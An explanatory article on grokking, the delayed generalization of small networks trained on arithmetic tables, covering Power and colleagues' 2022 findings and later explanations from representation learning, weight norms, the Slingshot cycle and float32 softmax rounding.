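# Grokking in 2022: the discovery of delayed generalization and the first explanations

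## What did Power and colleagues find, and why was it surprising?

Grokking is a pattern in which some neural networks learn to answer new examples correctly long after they have fit their training examples almost perfectly. In between, they fail on all other examples and show no visible progress. Alethea Power, Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards, Igor Babuschkin and Vedant Misra of OpenAI named the pattern in a paper titled *Grokking*. They presented an early version on 7 May 2021 at *The Role of Mathematical Reasoning in General Artificial Intelligence*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, and posted the full paper to the preprint server arXiv on 6 January 2022. OpenAI also released the code. The word comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where to grok something is to understand it so deeply that one becomes part of it.

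The networks were tiny and were trained on small arithmetic tables, but the result drew attention because it contradicted what most people who train networks expected.

### What usually happens in training

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. In each gradient step, the training program takes a batch of examples with known answers, measures how wrong the network is (the loss), and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the loss. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. Researchers keep other examples, the validation data, out of training and use them only to test the network. Validation accuracy is the share of these examples that the network answers correctly.

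When the inputs are symbols, the network first looks up a list of learned numbers for each symbol, its embedding. At the other end it computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible answer. If z_c is the logit for answer c, then the network's probability for c is

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k),

and the loss on one example is −log p(correct answer). Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, while the loss also depends on the size of the lead. Training loss can therefore keep falling long after training accuracy has reached 100%, simply because the network grows more confident in answers it already gets right. On validation data the same growing confidence, attached to wrong answers, pushes the loss up while accuracy stays where it was.

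Most later explanations of grokking involve the overall size of the weights, usually measured by the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay limits the norm by multiplying every weight by (1 − ηλ) at each step, in addition to the gradient update. The learning rate η sets the size of the steps, and λ is the strength of the decay. Power and colleagues mostly used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so decay alone shrank each weight by 0.1% per step.

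A network overfits when it improves on its training data by picking up details that do not carry over to new data. According to *Fundamentals of ML* in Deep Learning with Python, a current textbook chapter, validation performance rises at first and "inevitably" peaks, with any model and any dataset. The standard remedy is early stopping, which means interrupting training when the validation score stops improving. The chapter also shows why a perfect training score proves so little, by fitting a small network to handwritten digits with randomly shuffled labels, where there is no rule to find. There is also little reason to expect further learning once the training loss is close to zero, because the gradients are then close to zero too and the examples barely move the weights.

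Practitioners already knew that training for longer sometimes helps. Andrej Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) recommends early stopping but also advises against quitting when the validation loss levels off. Karpathy had once accidentally left a model training over a winter break and found in January that it had become state of the art. But that model was presumably already good, and no recipe covered a network that had been at chance level for hours.

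The nearest known exception was double descent. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers and translation models of many sizes and found that test error often falls, rises and falls again as the model grows. The peak lies where the model can only just fit its training set. They defined a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which it reaches roughly zero training error. Longer training raises that number, so a big enough network can cross the peak within a single run. In one experiment, they gave 20% of the training photographs a random wrong label. During training, the large networks' test error fell, rose as they approached a full fit, and fell again. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary for a general audience, adds that without such label noise the peak is smaller and easy to miss.

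So by 2020 there was good evidence that training past the point of overfitting could repair some of the damage. But the networks in those experiments had learned a good deal about the images before the damage began.

### Filling in a table of symbols

Power and colleagues chose a task with no noise and a rule that has no exceptions. The task uses a set of symbols and an operation ∘ that assigns a symbol c to every pair a, b. The results fill a square table in which each cell is an equation a∘b = c. The network trains on some of the cells and then has to fill in the rest.

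The symbols have no inner structure, so the input doesn't show that 12 comes after 11 or that it has two digits. The network can learn about a symbol only from the equations in which it appears. It therefore can't generalize in the most familiar way, by treating a new input like similar ones nearby. *Deep Learning with Python* still warns that deep learning will not help with a "fundamentally discrete" problem such as sorting a list, and filling in these tables is such a problem.

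It also means that two operations are the same task if they differ only in the names of the symbols. Multiplication and addition on a clock face are an example. Take the non-zero remainders modulo 5. Every one of them is a power of 2, which makes 2 a "primitive root" of 5:

| Remainder modulo 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As a power of 2 | 2⁰ | 2¹ | 2² | 2³ |
| New name (the exponent) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

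Multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, and modulo 5 the exponents wrap around at 4 because 2⁴ = 16 leaves remainder 1. For example, 4·3 = 12, which is 2 modulo 5. Renaming each number by its exponent turns this into 2 + 3 = 5, which is 1 modulo 4, and 1 is the new name of 2. A network that receives only arbitrary symbols cannot distinguish multiplication modulo 5 from addition modulo 4, although they look like different subjects to a person.

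The same holds for any prime, including the 97 that the team used for most of its tables. Division modulo 97 has 97 · 96 = 9,312 equations, since the divisor cannot be zero. In 96 of these, the dividend and the answer are both zero. The other 9,216 are subtraction modulo 96 with the numbers relabeled.

### A million steps of division

The network was a small version of the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. It had two layers, a width of 128 and about 400,000 weights, not counting the embeddings. It was trained to predict the last symbol of an equation from the symbols before it.

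In the best-known run, the team trained the network on half of the 9,312 division equations. Training accuracy was near perfect before step 1,000. Validation accuracy hardly improved for the first 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000, about a thousand times later. At the team's usual batch size of 512 equations, an epoch takes nine or ten steps, so by step 1,000,000 the network had gone through the same few thousand equations about a hundred thousand times.

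That run used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight to its recent gradients, but no weight decay, unlike most of the other experiments in the paper. Retellings can easily miss this detail. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024), for instance, says that models generalize rather than memorize if training includes regularization, the family of techniques that includes weight decay. That may well be true of most grokking experiments, but an explanation that requires an explicit penalty on the weights does not cover the most famous curve in the literature, which was produced without one.

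The long training was accidental. At a conference in September 2022, Power said that a team member had gone on vacation and forgotten to stop a run. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things* (2024) also reports that Burda and Edwards accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours.

Power and colleagues thought grokking might be distinct from double descent, for two reasons. In some of their runs the validation loss did rise and then fall a second time, but the second fall came tens of thousands of epochs after the training loss had first become very small, whereas the peak that Nakkiran and colleagues described occurs near the point where the network fits its data. Validation accuracy also stayed low and then climbed, rather than rising, falling and rising again. Xander Davies, Lauro Langosco and David Krueger later argued that both phenomena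 come from the different speeds at which a network learns different kinds of pattern. As *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) recounts, their work also produced grokking along the other axis of double descent, model size, using transformers trained on modular division. This is decent evidence that the two phenomena are related, but it does not by itself explain the thousandfold delay, which nobody had seen before.

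### Less data, much more time

The delay depended heavily on the training fraction, the share of the table that the network trains on. The team measured this most closely on S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where a∘b means doing one rearrangement after the other. Near a training fraction of 25–30%, removing one percentage point of the data, or 144 of the table's 14,400 equations, raised the median time to reach 99% validation accuracy by 40–50%.

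These increases compound, so over five percentage points they multiply the time by roughly five to eight (1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4 to 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6). Only the second stage took longer. The time needed to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall with less data, as one would expect when there is less to memorize.

Normally, a network trained on less data ends up with a lower score. Here, over a range of training fractions, the final score stayed at 100%, but with less data the network needed more training steps to reach it. The team found the same steep growth in training steps on every table that their networks managed to learn. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), which measures how much of the table a very small network needs, credits Power and colleagues with already observing that the fraction matters. Later theories predict a critical amount of data below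 which the network never generalizes.

The networks did not generalize on some operations. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they memorized the training examples but did not generalize, even when trained on 95% of the table. They did learn an operation that divides x by y when y is odd and subtracts y from x when y is even, although no single simple formula describes it, so irregularity alone did not prevent generalization. Operations in which the order of the inputs makes no difference tended to need less data than similar ones in which it does. Power and colleagues suspected that this was partly because a transformer can easily ignore the order of its inputs.

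"Never generalized" means only that a run didn't generalize within its step budget, which was usually 100,000 steps. The division run would have counted as a failure by that standard. The runs are not strictly comparable, since the cubic was trained with weight decay, which helps generalization. But when the time to generalize grows this steeply, it is hard to tell a very slow success from a real failure in a finite experiment. Hattie Zhou, an AI researcher who was not involved in the work, expressed this worry to MIT Technology Review: "Can we ever be confident that models have stopped learning?"

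### What helped

To compare training methods, the team fixed the budget at 100,000 steps on S5 and measured how much of the table each method needed. Weight decay helped most, more than halving the amount of data needed compared with most of the other changes they tried. Why it helps became one of the main disputes of 2022. Power and colleagues found one clue when they let the weights decay towards their random starting values instead of towards zero. This also helped, but less. They concluded that small weights suit these tasks, but that this only partly explains why weight decay works.

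Noise also helped, whether it came from computing gradients on small batches or from adding random numbers to the weights. The learning rate had to be within a range of about a factor of ten. But with a large enough share of the table, some networks generalized without weight decay or added noise, and even when every step used the whole training set. The comparison measures how much data the networks needed to generalize, which is only indirect evidence of how long the delay would be at a given training fraction.

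In another experiment, the team replaced the answers to some training equations with answers from other equations, making most of them wrong, and left the validation data unchanged. Every network still reached 100% training accuracy at some point, wrong answers included. Up to 1,000 replaced answers made little difference to generalization, but 2,000 or 3,000 did real harm. The networks evidently had far more capacity than memorization required, so a lack of capacity cannot be what forced them to find the rule. A team at the University of Maryland later found that grokked networks gave the correct answer even for corrupted training entries, Quanta Magazine reports. The two findings are compatible if a network can memorize the errors first and discard them later.

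### Flat minima and circles

Power and colleagues suggested that the delay might occur because noise in training slowly moves a network from a sharp, memorizing solution to a flatter and simpler one. These solutions are minima, settings of the weights with low loss. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. An old idea is that flat minima generalize better.

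Their evidence was a single preliminary test. They trained many networks on S5 from different random starts, stopped when about half had reached high validation accuracy, and measured the sharpness of each. Sharper networks had lower accuracy, with a rank correlation of about −0.80. This association is strong but comes from one dataset and one moment in training. The same correlation would appear whether flatness caused generalization or the general rule, once learned, happened to produce flat minima. The runs that generalized with the whole training set in every step are also weak evidence against batch noise as the main cause. Power and colleagues called the result suggestive and left it to others to test the explanation.

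They found a more concrete hint in the weights. Each possible answer has its own row of numbers in the network's output layer, which is used to compute its logit. The team plotted these rows in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. For some networks trained on modular addition, the 97 answers formed a ring, and a line joining each number to the one 8 larger ran around it. For S5, the rearrangements formed clusters that matched known subdivisions of the group. The structure was clearer in networks trained with weight decay.

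The network had received only arbitrary symbols, so any order in the pictures had to come from the equations. However, t-SNE can distort the larger shape of the data, and the pictures came from selected networks after training. They showed that some successful networks arrange their symbols in a way that fits the arithmetic, but not when the arrangement forms, whether generalization depends on it, or what calculation the network performs with it.

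## Can the slow formation of good representations explain the delay?

The rings and clusters that Power and colleagues found in trained networks suggest that a network generalizes late because it takes a long time to arrange its symbols properly. In May 2022, six physicists at MIT turned this idea into a mathematical theory in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022), which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. They asked how networks generalize on these tables at all, why the time to generalize rises sharply as the training set shrinks towards a critical size, and under what conditions generalization comes late. Their theory answers the first two questions, but they relied mostly on experiments for the third, which is the puzzle of grokking itself.

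### Parallelograms

Most of the theory concerns ordinary addition, without wrap-around, and a network much simpler than a transformer. The network looks up the embeddings of the two inputs, adds them, and passes the sum to a "decoder", a small network that picks the answer:

(a, b) → Dec(E_a + E_b).

Training adjusts both the embeddings and the decoder. The order of the inputs doesn't affect the sum, so 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 count as one example, and the digits from 0 to 9 give 55 examples. The answers, like the inputs, are arbitrary labels.

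Suppose the network has trained on 6 + 8 but not on 5 + 9. If E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8, the decoder receives the same input for both sums, so once it has learned to output 14 for 6 + 8, it also outputs 14 for 5 + 9. Four embeddings with E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n are the corners of a parallelogram, with i and j at opposite corners. Such a parallelogram is possible whenever i + j = m + n, and Liu and colleagues defined a representation quality index (RQI) as the share of these possible parallelograms that the embeddings form. The index is 1 if the embeddings lie evenly spaced on a line and close to 0 if they are random. A network can generalize well with an index below 1. In one pair of networks, the one with an index of 0.6 got 90% of the validation examples right, and the one with an index of 0 got 10%.

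To see where parallelograms come from, imagine an ideal decoder that fits all the training examples and never gives the same output for two different inputs. Two training pairs with the same answer must then reach the decoder as the same point. With the digits 0 to 3, training on (0,2) and (1,1) forces

E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1, so E_2 − E_1 = E_1 − E_0.

Training on (0,3) and (1,2) forces

E_0 + E_3 = E_1 + E_2, so E_3 − E_2 = E_1 − E_0.

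All three gaps are equal, so the digits lie evenly spaced on a line. Therefore E_1 + E_3 = 2E_2, although the network has not yet trained on any pair that adds up to 4. If we then add (2,2) to the training set, the decoder learns the label for the point 2E_2. The unseen pair (1,3) lands on the same point, so the network gets it right.

If either equation is missing, this no longer works. The table gives positions on a line that satisfy each set of equations.

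| Training pairs, besides (2,2) | Possible positions of 0, 1, 2, 3 | E_1 + E_3 | 2E_2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,2), (1,1) | 0, 1, 2, 7 | 8 | 4 |
| (0,3), (1,2) | 0, 1, 5, 6 | 7 | 10 |
| All four | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 |

In the first two rows, the decoder receives (1,3) as a point it was not trained to label. Even a perfect line can't help with every pair. Only 2 + 3 adds up to 5, so if that pair is missing from the training set, the decoder has no example from which to learn its label.

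Liu and colleagues predicted a network's accuracy by counting the unseen pairs that coincide with a trained pair in this way. The predictions fit well for the ten digits when each embedding was a single number. They fit less well for the rearrangements of three objects, where networks did better than predicted, so there must be another way to generalize. The index is also too strict for embeddings with many dimensions. A network could line up its symbols along one dimension, ignore the others, and generalize well with an index near 0.

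### How long the line takes to form

In real training, the embeddings and the decoder change together in complicated ways. Physicists often handle such systems with an "effective theory", a simpler model that keeps only a few quantities and still reproduces the behaviour of interest. Here, Liu and colleagues dropped the decoder altogether and assumed that the embeddings move downhill on an effective loss,

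ℓ_eff = (1/Z_0) · average of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|², with Z_0 = Σ_k |E_k|².

The average is over pairs of training examples with the same answer, so the loss is zero when the embeddings in every such pair form a parallelogram. Dividing by Z_0 prevents the loss from being reduced just by shrinking all the embeddings toward zero.

Take embeddings that are single numbers and collect them in a list R. The average is quadratic in R, so its gradient is linear, and the motion follows

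dR/dt = −H R,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average, divided by Z_0. (The exact gradient has one more term, but it only rescales all the embeddings together.) Now write R as a sum of eigenvectors v_i of H, the directions that H merely multiplies by a number λ_i. Each part then decays separately:

R(t) = Σ_i a_i exp(−λ_i t) v_i.

Two of the λ's are always zero, because shifting all the embeddings or stretching the whole line breaks no parallelogram. The other parts are departures from the line. The slowest of them decays at the rate λ_3, the third-smallest value, so it shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) in time 1/λ_3, or 1/(λ_3 η) steps with a learning rate of η.

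For the digits 0 to 3, with Z_0 set to 1, λ_3 is zero if either equation is missing. It is about 2.8 with both equations, and 4 if the training set also includes (1,3), which supplies the third. This explains the critical size. With less data than that, λ_3 is zero and the line never forms, while above it, more data generally makes the line form sooner.

For the ten digits, the theory predicts that a random training set will probably force the embeddings onto a line once the training fraction exceeds about 0.4, or 22 of the 55 pairs. In training runs, the number of steps needed to reach an index of 0.95 rose sharply near the same fraction. This is the theory's best result, because the prediction comes from counting equations and was not fitted to the networks.

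The match in timing is looser. In both the theory and an actual run, the digits settled onto a line after about 3/(λ_3 η) steps, but they took somewhat different paths. Across many runs, the predicted times matched only the trend. The paper's text gives the prediction as 1/(λ_3 η), but its plot shows half of that, so the constant is unreliable.

The critical fraction also depends on the modulus M, so 0.4 is not universal. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), Yuandong Tian proved that learning useful features of addition modulo M takes a two-layer network on the order of M log M examples. The full table has M² entries, so the critical fraction falls roughly as (log M)/M, and experiments with different moduli followed this curve.

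The choice of training pairs also matters. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on half the table for addition modulo 97, the usual setting for grokking, but always put (a,b) and (b,a) on the same side of the split. Validation accuracy stayed low in all their runs. Grokking gradually returned as they lowered the share of mirrored pairs kept together towards 70%. A random split keeps about 50% of them together.

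The parallelogram theory only partly fits this result. It implies that the content of the training set matters as well as its size, because it counts independent equations. But the toy network adds its two embeddings, so it treats (a,b) and (b,a) as the same from the start. A transformer has to learn this symmetry from examples, and when the split keeps mirrored pairs together, learning it doesn't help on the validation set. The toy network's built-in addition therefore removed part of the problem that the original networks had to solve.

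### Four phases

To find out when generalization comes late, Liu and colleagues trained the toy network with many combinations of learning rates and weight decay, and sorted the runs into four phases:

| Phase | Over 90% training accuracy within 100,000 steps | Over 90% validation accuracy within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
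| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

The cut-offs are arbitrary. By these criteria, Power and colleagues' best-known division run would count as memorization, because it generalized too late.

When the decoder learned fast and the embeddings slowly, the network memorized. When the decoder learned extremely slowly, the network took a long time to generalize because the decoder itself took so long to train. The network did best when the embeddings learned somewhat faster than the decoder. When a fast decoder had strong weight decay, the network could not even fit the training data. The grokking phase lay between the comprehension and memorization phases, and Liu and colleagues concluded that grokking is a symptom of badly chosen training settings.

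A decoder that learns quickly can plausibly slow the formation of good representations. It can attach the right label to each training sum, wherever the sum lies, before the embeddings have moved far. Little gradient is then left to pull sums with the same answer together. Such a decoder is far from ideal because it gives many different points the same label. A small experiment with the digits 0 to 3 supports this explanation. The training set implied all three possible parallelograms, but networks formed fewer of them when the decoder's learning rate was ten times that of the embeddings than when it was one tenth.

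But this explanation comes from outside the effective theory. The team made the phase diagrams for the ten digits with 45 of the 55 pairs in the training set, about twice the critical fraction. With that much data, λ_3 is almost certain to be positive, so the theory alone implies that every run should generalize, but many did not. The team's derivation of the effective loss from an ordinary training loss doesn't account for a fast decoder either. It uses a linear decoder and lets the decoder's learning rate go to zero, in which case sums with the same label attract each other as if joined by springs. In a network that groks, however, the decoder fits the training set before the network generalizes. The theory therefore predicts how long structure takes to form, but it doesn't include the memorization that comes first. The claim that a fast decoder causes the delay rests on the phase diagrams.

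Yuandong Tian later explained some of the missing dynamics, again for two-layer networks. At first the gradient reaching the hidden layer is mostly noise, so the output layer fits the training data using random features. Weight decay then leaves a small error, whose gradient carries information about the labels back to the hidden layer, which starts to learn useful features. In this account, memorization gets in the way of good representations but also produces the signal that builds them. There are exceptions, such as when the initial output weights are very small and a useful signal reaches the hidden layer from the start.

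There is also more direct evidence that slow embeddings cause delay. In *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave a simple network the two inputs as plain numbers. It learned modular addition with no delay but failed to generalize on modular multiplication. With trainable embeddings it learned both, after a delay. When they set the learning rate of the embeddings to ten times that of the other weights, generalization came much sooner on all four tasks they tried. This result is more convincing than the comparison between plain numbers and embeddings, because replacing numbers with embeddings also hides their order, which changes the task as well as the network.

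### From lines to circles

Liu and colleagues also trained a transformer on addition modulo 53. They report that after 1,000 steps it had fit the training set but got only 10% of the validation examples right. Its embeddings, projected onto the two directions in which they varied most, showed no order. After 20,000 steps, validation accuracy was 100% and the projected embeddings formed a circle. Power and colleagues had shown such projections only for finished networks, so this was the first evidence of when the structure forms.

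The delay was also easy to remove. Strong dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, cut the time to generalize to below 1,000 steps and eliminated the delay. Moderate weight decay on the decoder also helped. Both methods make memorization harder, so the results are consistent with a race between the embeddings and the decoder. They don't rule out other explanations, because dropout and weight decay change much else in training.

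The circle fits the theory poorly. A parallelogram whose corners lie on a circle must be a rectangle, and its diagonals pass through the centre. With 53 evenly spaced points, no two are directly opposite each other, so a perfect circle contains no parallelograms. Its quality index is therefore 0, although the network generalizes perfectly. On the circle, sums with the same answer lie on the same line through the centre but at different distances from it, so the decoder has to learn to ignore the distance. Liu and colleagues recognized the general problem and suggested defining parallelograms by a distance that takes the decoder into account, but they did not work this out. Their formula for the critical size and their time scale therefore apply to ordinary addition. Only the looser idea that structure in the embeddings matters carries over to modular addition, where people had actually seen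 grokking.

Later work has supported that looser idea. A circle that appears at the same time as generalization might be a by-product, so the test is to give a network good embeddings from the start. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) did this in *Let Me Grok for You* for addition modulo 113, with a quarter of the table as training data. When they represented each number by sines and cosines, which give its position on several circles, the network memorized and generalized at the same time. The usual delay appeared when they used codes that contain no information about the order of the numbers, and also when they used embeddings from an OpenAI language model, which contain general information about numbers.

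Sines and cosines nearly supply the solution, so Xu and colleagues also tried embeddings learned by another network. They trained a small network until it reached 30% test accuracy and used its embeddings to initialize an eight-layer transformer. The transformer then generalized with little delay, and the total computing time, including that for the small network, was about a fifth of what the transformer needed from scratch. In a related experiment, the transfer worked well only if the small network had begun to grok. Good embeddings are therefore enough to remove most of the delay in these tasks, but the experiments do not explain why networks take so long to learn them.

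### Does more data always help?

Above the critical size, λ_3 rises on average with the training fraction, so the theory implies that more data leads to faster generalization. This agrees with Power and colleagues' measurements but does not hold for every task.

*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) trained small transformers to fill in the Needleman–Wunsch matrix, a table of scores that biologists use to align two DNA sequences. Each input was a pair of five-letter strings, and an answer counted as correct only if all 36 entries were right. The networks reached high validation accuracy in the fewest training steps at an intermediate dataset size. With more data, they needed more steps. On three-digit multiplication, by contrast, extra data first sped up generalization and then made little difference.

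Part of this comes from measuring training in steps rather than passes over the dataset. The team used 160 examples per step, so 50,000 steps amount to 1,600 passes over a dataset of 5,000 examples but only 80 over one of 100,000. Larger datasets did need fewer passes.

That cannot be the whole explanation, though. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compute the product of 6 unknown inputs out of 20, each +1 or −1, using the whole training set at every step. Training took 1,500 steps with 16,384 examples, but more than 2,000 with all 1,048,576 possible examples. For modular addition on numbers written out in digits, starting with a small dataset and enlarging it later also worked better than using a large one throughout.

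Both teams suspect that chance correlations in a small sample can help the network learn. In Rule 90, which So and colleagues studied, a cell in a row of zeros and ones becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Over all possible rows, the value of a single neighbour is uncorrelated with the result, but in a small random sample the two usually correlate slightly, which gives the network something to start from. When they biased the training rows towards ones, networks trained on large datasets learned the rule in far fewer steps, even though the validation rows were unbiased. They did not measure such correlations in the matrix task, so the explanation is less certain there.

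These results don't refute the theory near the critical size, where generalization is barely possible and more data does help. The slowdown in the matrix task appears at sizes where training and validation accuracy already rise together, so there is no delay for more data to shorten. But the same experiments cast doubt on the idea that memorization has to finish before generalization can start. In the matrix task, So and colleagues attached four random bits to every answer, which a network can only memorize. With large datasets, the networks fit the 36 matrix entries before they had memorized the four bits, and validation accuracy was already rising while much of the memorizing remained.

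## Do large weights or the optimizer cause the delay?

The parallelogram theory does not explain what moves the weights once a network has fit its training examples and the gradients are almost zero. In 2022, one group proposed weight decay and another proposed a recurring instability in the Adam optimizer.

### The L and the U

Ziming Liu, who had led the work on parallelograms, developed the idea about large weights in October 2022. In *Omnigrok*, Ziming Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) asked how well a network can do at each weight norm. They held the norm w fixed by rescaling the weights after every step, trained the network until it stopped improving, and recorded its training and test loss. They repeated this for many values of w and got two curves, one of training loss against w and one of test loss against w.

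As a function of weight norm, the training loss is L-shaped. Below a critical norm w_c the network cannot fit the training data, and above it the loss stays near zero. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point near w_c. Above w_c, many weight settings fit the training examples, but most of them give wrong answers on other examples.

Suppose that training starts at a large norm w₀. The network quickly finds a nearby setting that fits the training data. The gradient is then close to zero, so only weight decay still acts. With a decay strength of γ (the λ of the earlier sections),

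dw/dt = −γw, so w(t) = w₀ exp(−γt).

If the network generalizes once its norm has fallen to w_c, setting w(t) = w_c and taking logarithms gives the length of the wait:

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ.

Here t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Doubling the initial norm only adds a constant to the wait, but cutting γ from 1 to 0.03 multiplies it by 1/0.03, or about 33.

Ziming Liu and colleagues tested this range of γ on a toy problem, in which a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of another from 100 examples. They started the learner at twice the usual norm. The test loss was lowest near the usual norm, so the weights had to shrink by half. At the learning rate of 0.0003, the formula gives about 2,300 steps for γ = 1 and 77,000 for γ = 0.03. In the experiment, the time to reach 95% test accuracy rose in inverse proportion to γ, while the time to fit the training data stayed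 the same. Without weight decay, the network did not generalize. Networks that started at half the usual norm generalized quickly regardless of weight decay. A transformer trained on addition modulo 113 showed the same inverse relationship over roughly two orders of magnitude.

### Grokking on images, text and molecules

If large weights cause the delay, enlarging the initial weights should produce grokking in ordinary tasks. Ziming Liu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images and enlarged the initial weights, multiplying them by 9 in one set of runs. The network fit the training images quickly, but test accuracy rose much later.

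The effect was weaker on other datasets. With 1,000 IMDb film reviews for training and initial weights six times the usual size, the network fit the data within about 100 steps and began to generalize at around step 1,000, without a sharp jump. On QM9, a dataset of molecules, the network predicted how easily an electric field distorts a molecule. With 200 training molecules and initial weights three times the usual size, the test loss dropped sharply at around step 10,000. With the usual initial weights, none of these tasks showed grokking.

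The formula does not explain all of this. The QM9 runs had no weight decay, so something else must have moved the weights. On MNIST, networks with very little weight decay generalized sooner than the formula predicts.

These experiments show that large weights can cause a delay, but grokking on arithmetic happens with ordinary initial weights. The team explained this by arguing that w_c depends on the embeddings. If the digits 0 to 9 lie evenly spaced on a line, the decoder has to label only 19 different sums. If their embeddings are random, it has to label 55 different pairs, which takes larger weights. The weights a network needs to memorize with random embeddings are therefore too large once the embeddings become ordered.

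A transformer trained on addition modulo 113 fit this explanation. Its weight norm peaked during memorization and fell below its initial value as the network generalized. When the team held the norm at 0.8 times its usual initial value throughout training, training and test accuracy rose almost together. This experiment is the paper's best evidence because it changes the norm directly in the setting where people first saw grokking. But it compares only one fixed norm with ordinary training, so it cannot show that generalization requires a particular norm.

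### The Slingshot mechanism

Weight decay cannot explain Power and colleagues' best-known run, which had none. A team at Apple had studied this case a few months earlier, in June 2022. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, trained a similar transformer on division modulo 97, with Adam and no weight decay. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but validation accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000. Meanwhile the last layer went through a repeating cycle:

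1. The norm of its weights grows rapidly. The training loss is very low, and the features (the numbers that the earlier layers pass to the last one) hardly change.
2. The training loss suddenly spikes, and the network gets some training examples wrong again.
3. The norm levels off while the features change quickly. The loss falls back, and after a while the norm starts to grow again.

Validation accuracy often jumped when the norm stopped growing. Without explicit regularization, grokking almost always came with these cycles.

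Adam's update rule suggests why the optimizer matters. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and changes the weight by

η m / (√v + ε).

Dividing by √v keeps the updates at a similar size even when the gradients become tiny. The small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, limits how much this division amplifies small gradients. When Thilak and colleagues raised ε, the cycles became rarer and generalization came later. At ε = 10⁻⁵ there were no cycles, and the network had not generalized after 500,000 updates. They also found no cycles with stochastic gradient descent, which does not rescale the gradients. With that optimizer, the network had not generalized on the division task after 1.5 million updates at any of three learning rates.

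Neither experiment isolates the effect of the spikes, though. A larger ε makes every step smaller once the gradients are tiny, so it may halt training. Gradient descent may also be too slow. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Hanqing Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that gradient descent would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok with this loss and no weight decay.

Thilak and colleagues also found that networks could generalize without the spikes. With enough weight decay, both the cycle and the long delay disappeared. They suggested that controlling the norm might matter most, but said they had no satisfactory theory of the spikes.

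### A rounding error

The spikes came from computer arithmetic. Programs often compute a network's loss in float32, a format with about seven significant digits. Float32 can represent numbers as small as 10⁻³⁸, but near 1 its neighbouring values are about 10⁻⁷ apart. If a program adds 0.00000003 to 1 in float32, the result is exactly 1.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give an example with three possible answers. The logits are 9, −9 and −9, and the first answer is correct. Standard programs subtract the largest logit from all of them, which leaves 0, −18 and −18. The probability of the correct answer is then

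p = 1 / (1 + 2e⁻¹⁸) ≈ 1 / (1 + 0.00000003),

which float32 rounds to 1. The gradient of the loss is p − 1 for the correct logit and simply the answer's probability for each wrong one:

| Calculation | Gradient, correct answer | Gradient, each wrong answer | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | −3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Standard float32 | 0 | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ |

In exact arithmetic, training raises the correct logit and lowers the wrong ones. In float32, once the correct logit exceeds the log-sum-exp of the wrong logits by about 16.6, its gradient rounds to zero and training only lowers the wrong ones. The remaining gradients are tiny, but Adam enlarges them.

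In 2022, Neel Nanda, who was reverse-engineering a grokked network, linked the spikes to float32 rounding. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues showed in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) that the rounding can also stop a network from generalizing. They called the error Softmax Collapse, after the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities.

They trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With enough training data, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped when the error set in. Using float64, which has about sixteen digits, delayed the error and let accuracy rise further. With only 40% of the table, the float32 error set in before test accuracy began to rise. When the team deliberately set the correct answers' gradients to zero, generalization stopped in much the same way. They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that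 grows more slowly, and called the result StableMax. Networks using StableMax grokked on 40% of the table without weight decay. A rounding error therefore caused some of the failures that researchers had attributed to a lack of regularization.

Prieto and colleagues also proposed a cause for the delay itself. They found that once a network gets every training example right, the gradient mostly scales up all its logits, which doesn't change its answers. When they removed that part of the gradient, the networks generalized quickly, without the usual period of overfitting.

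### From rounding to spikes

In May 2026, Hanqing Liu and colleagues showed that the rounding causes the Slingshot cycle, which Prieto and colleagues had not established. Normally the gradients for all the answers add up to zero, so the average of the last layer's rows stays fixed. After the rounding they no longer do, and the average drifts in the direction opposite to the average feature. This drift pushes the features further the other way. The two reinforce each other and grow exponentially, which explains the rapid growth of the norm.

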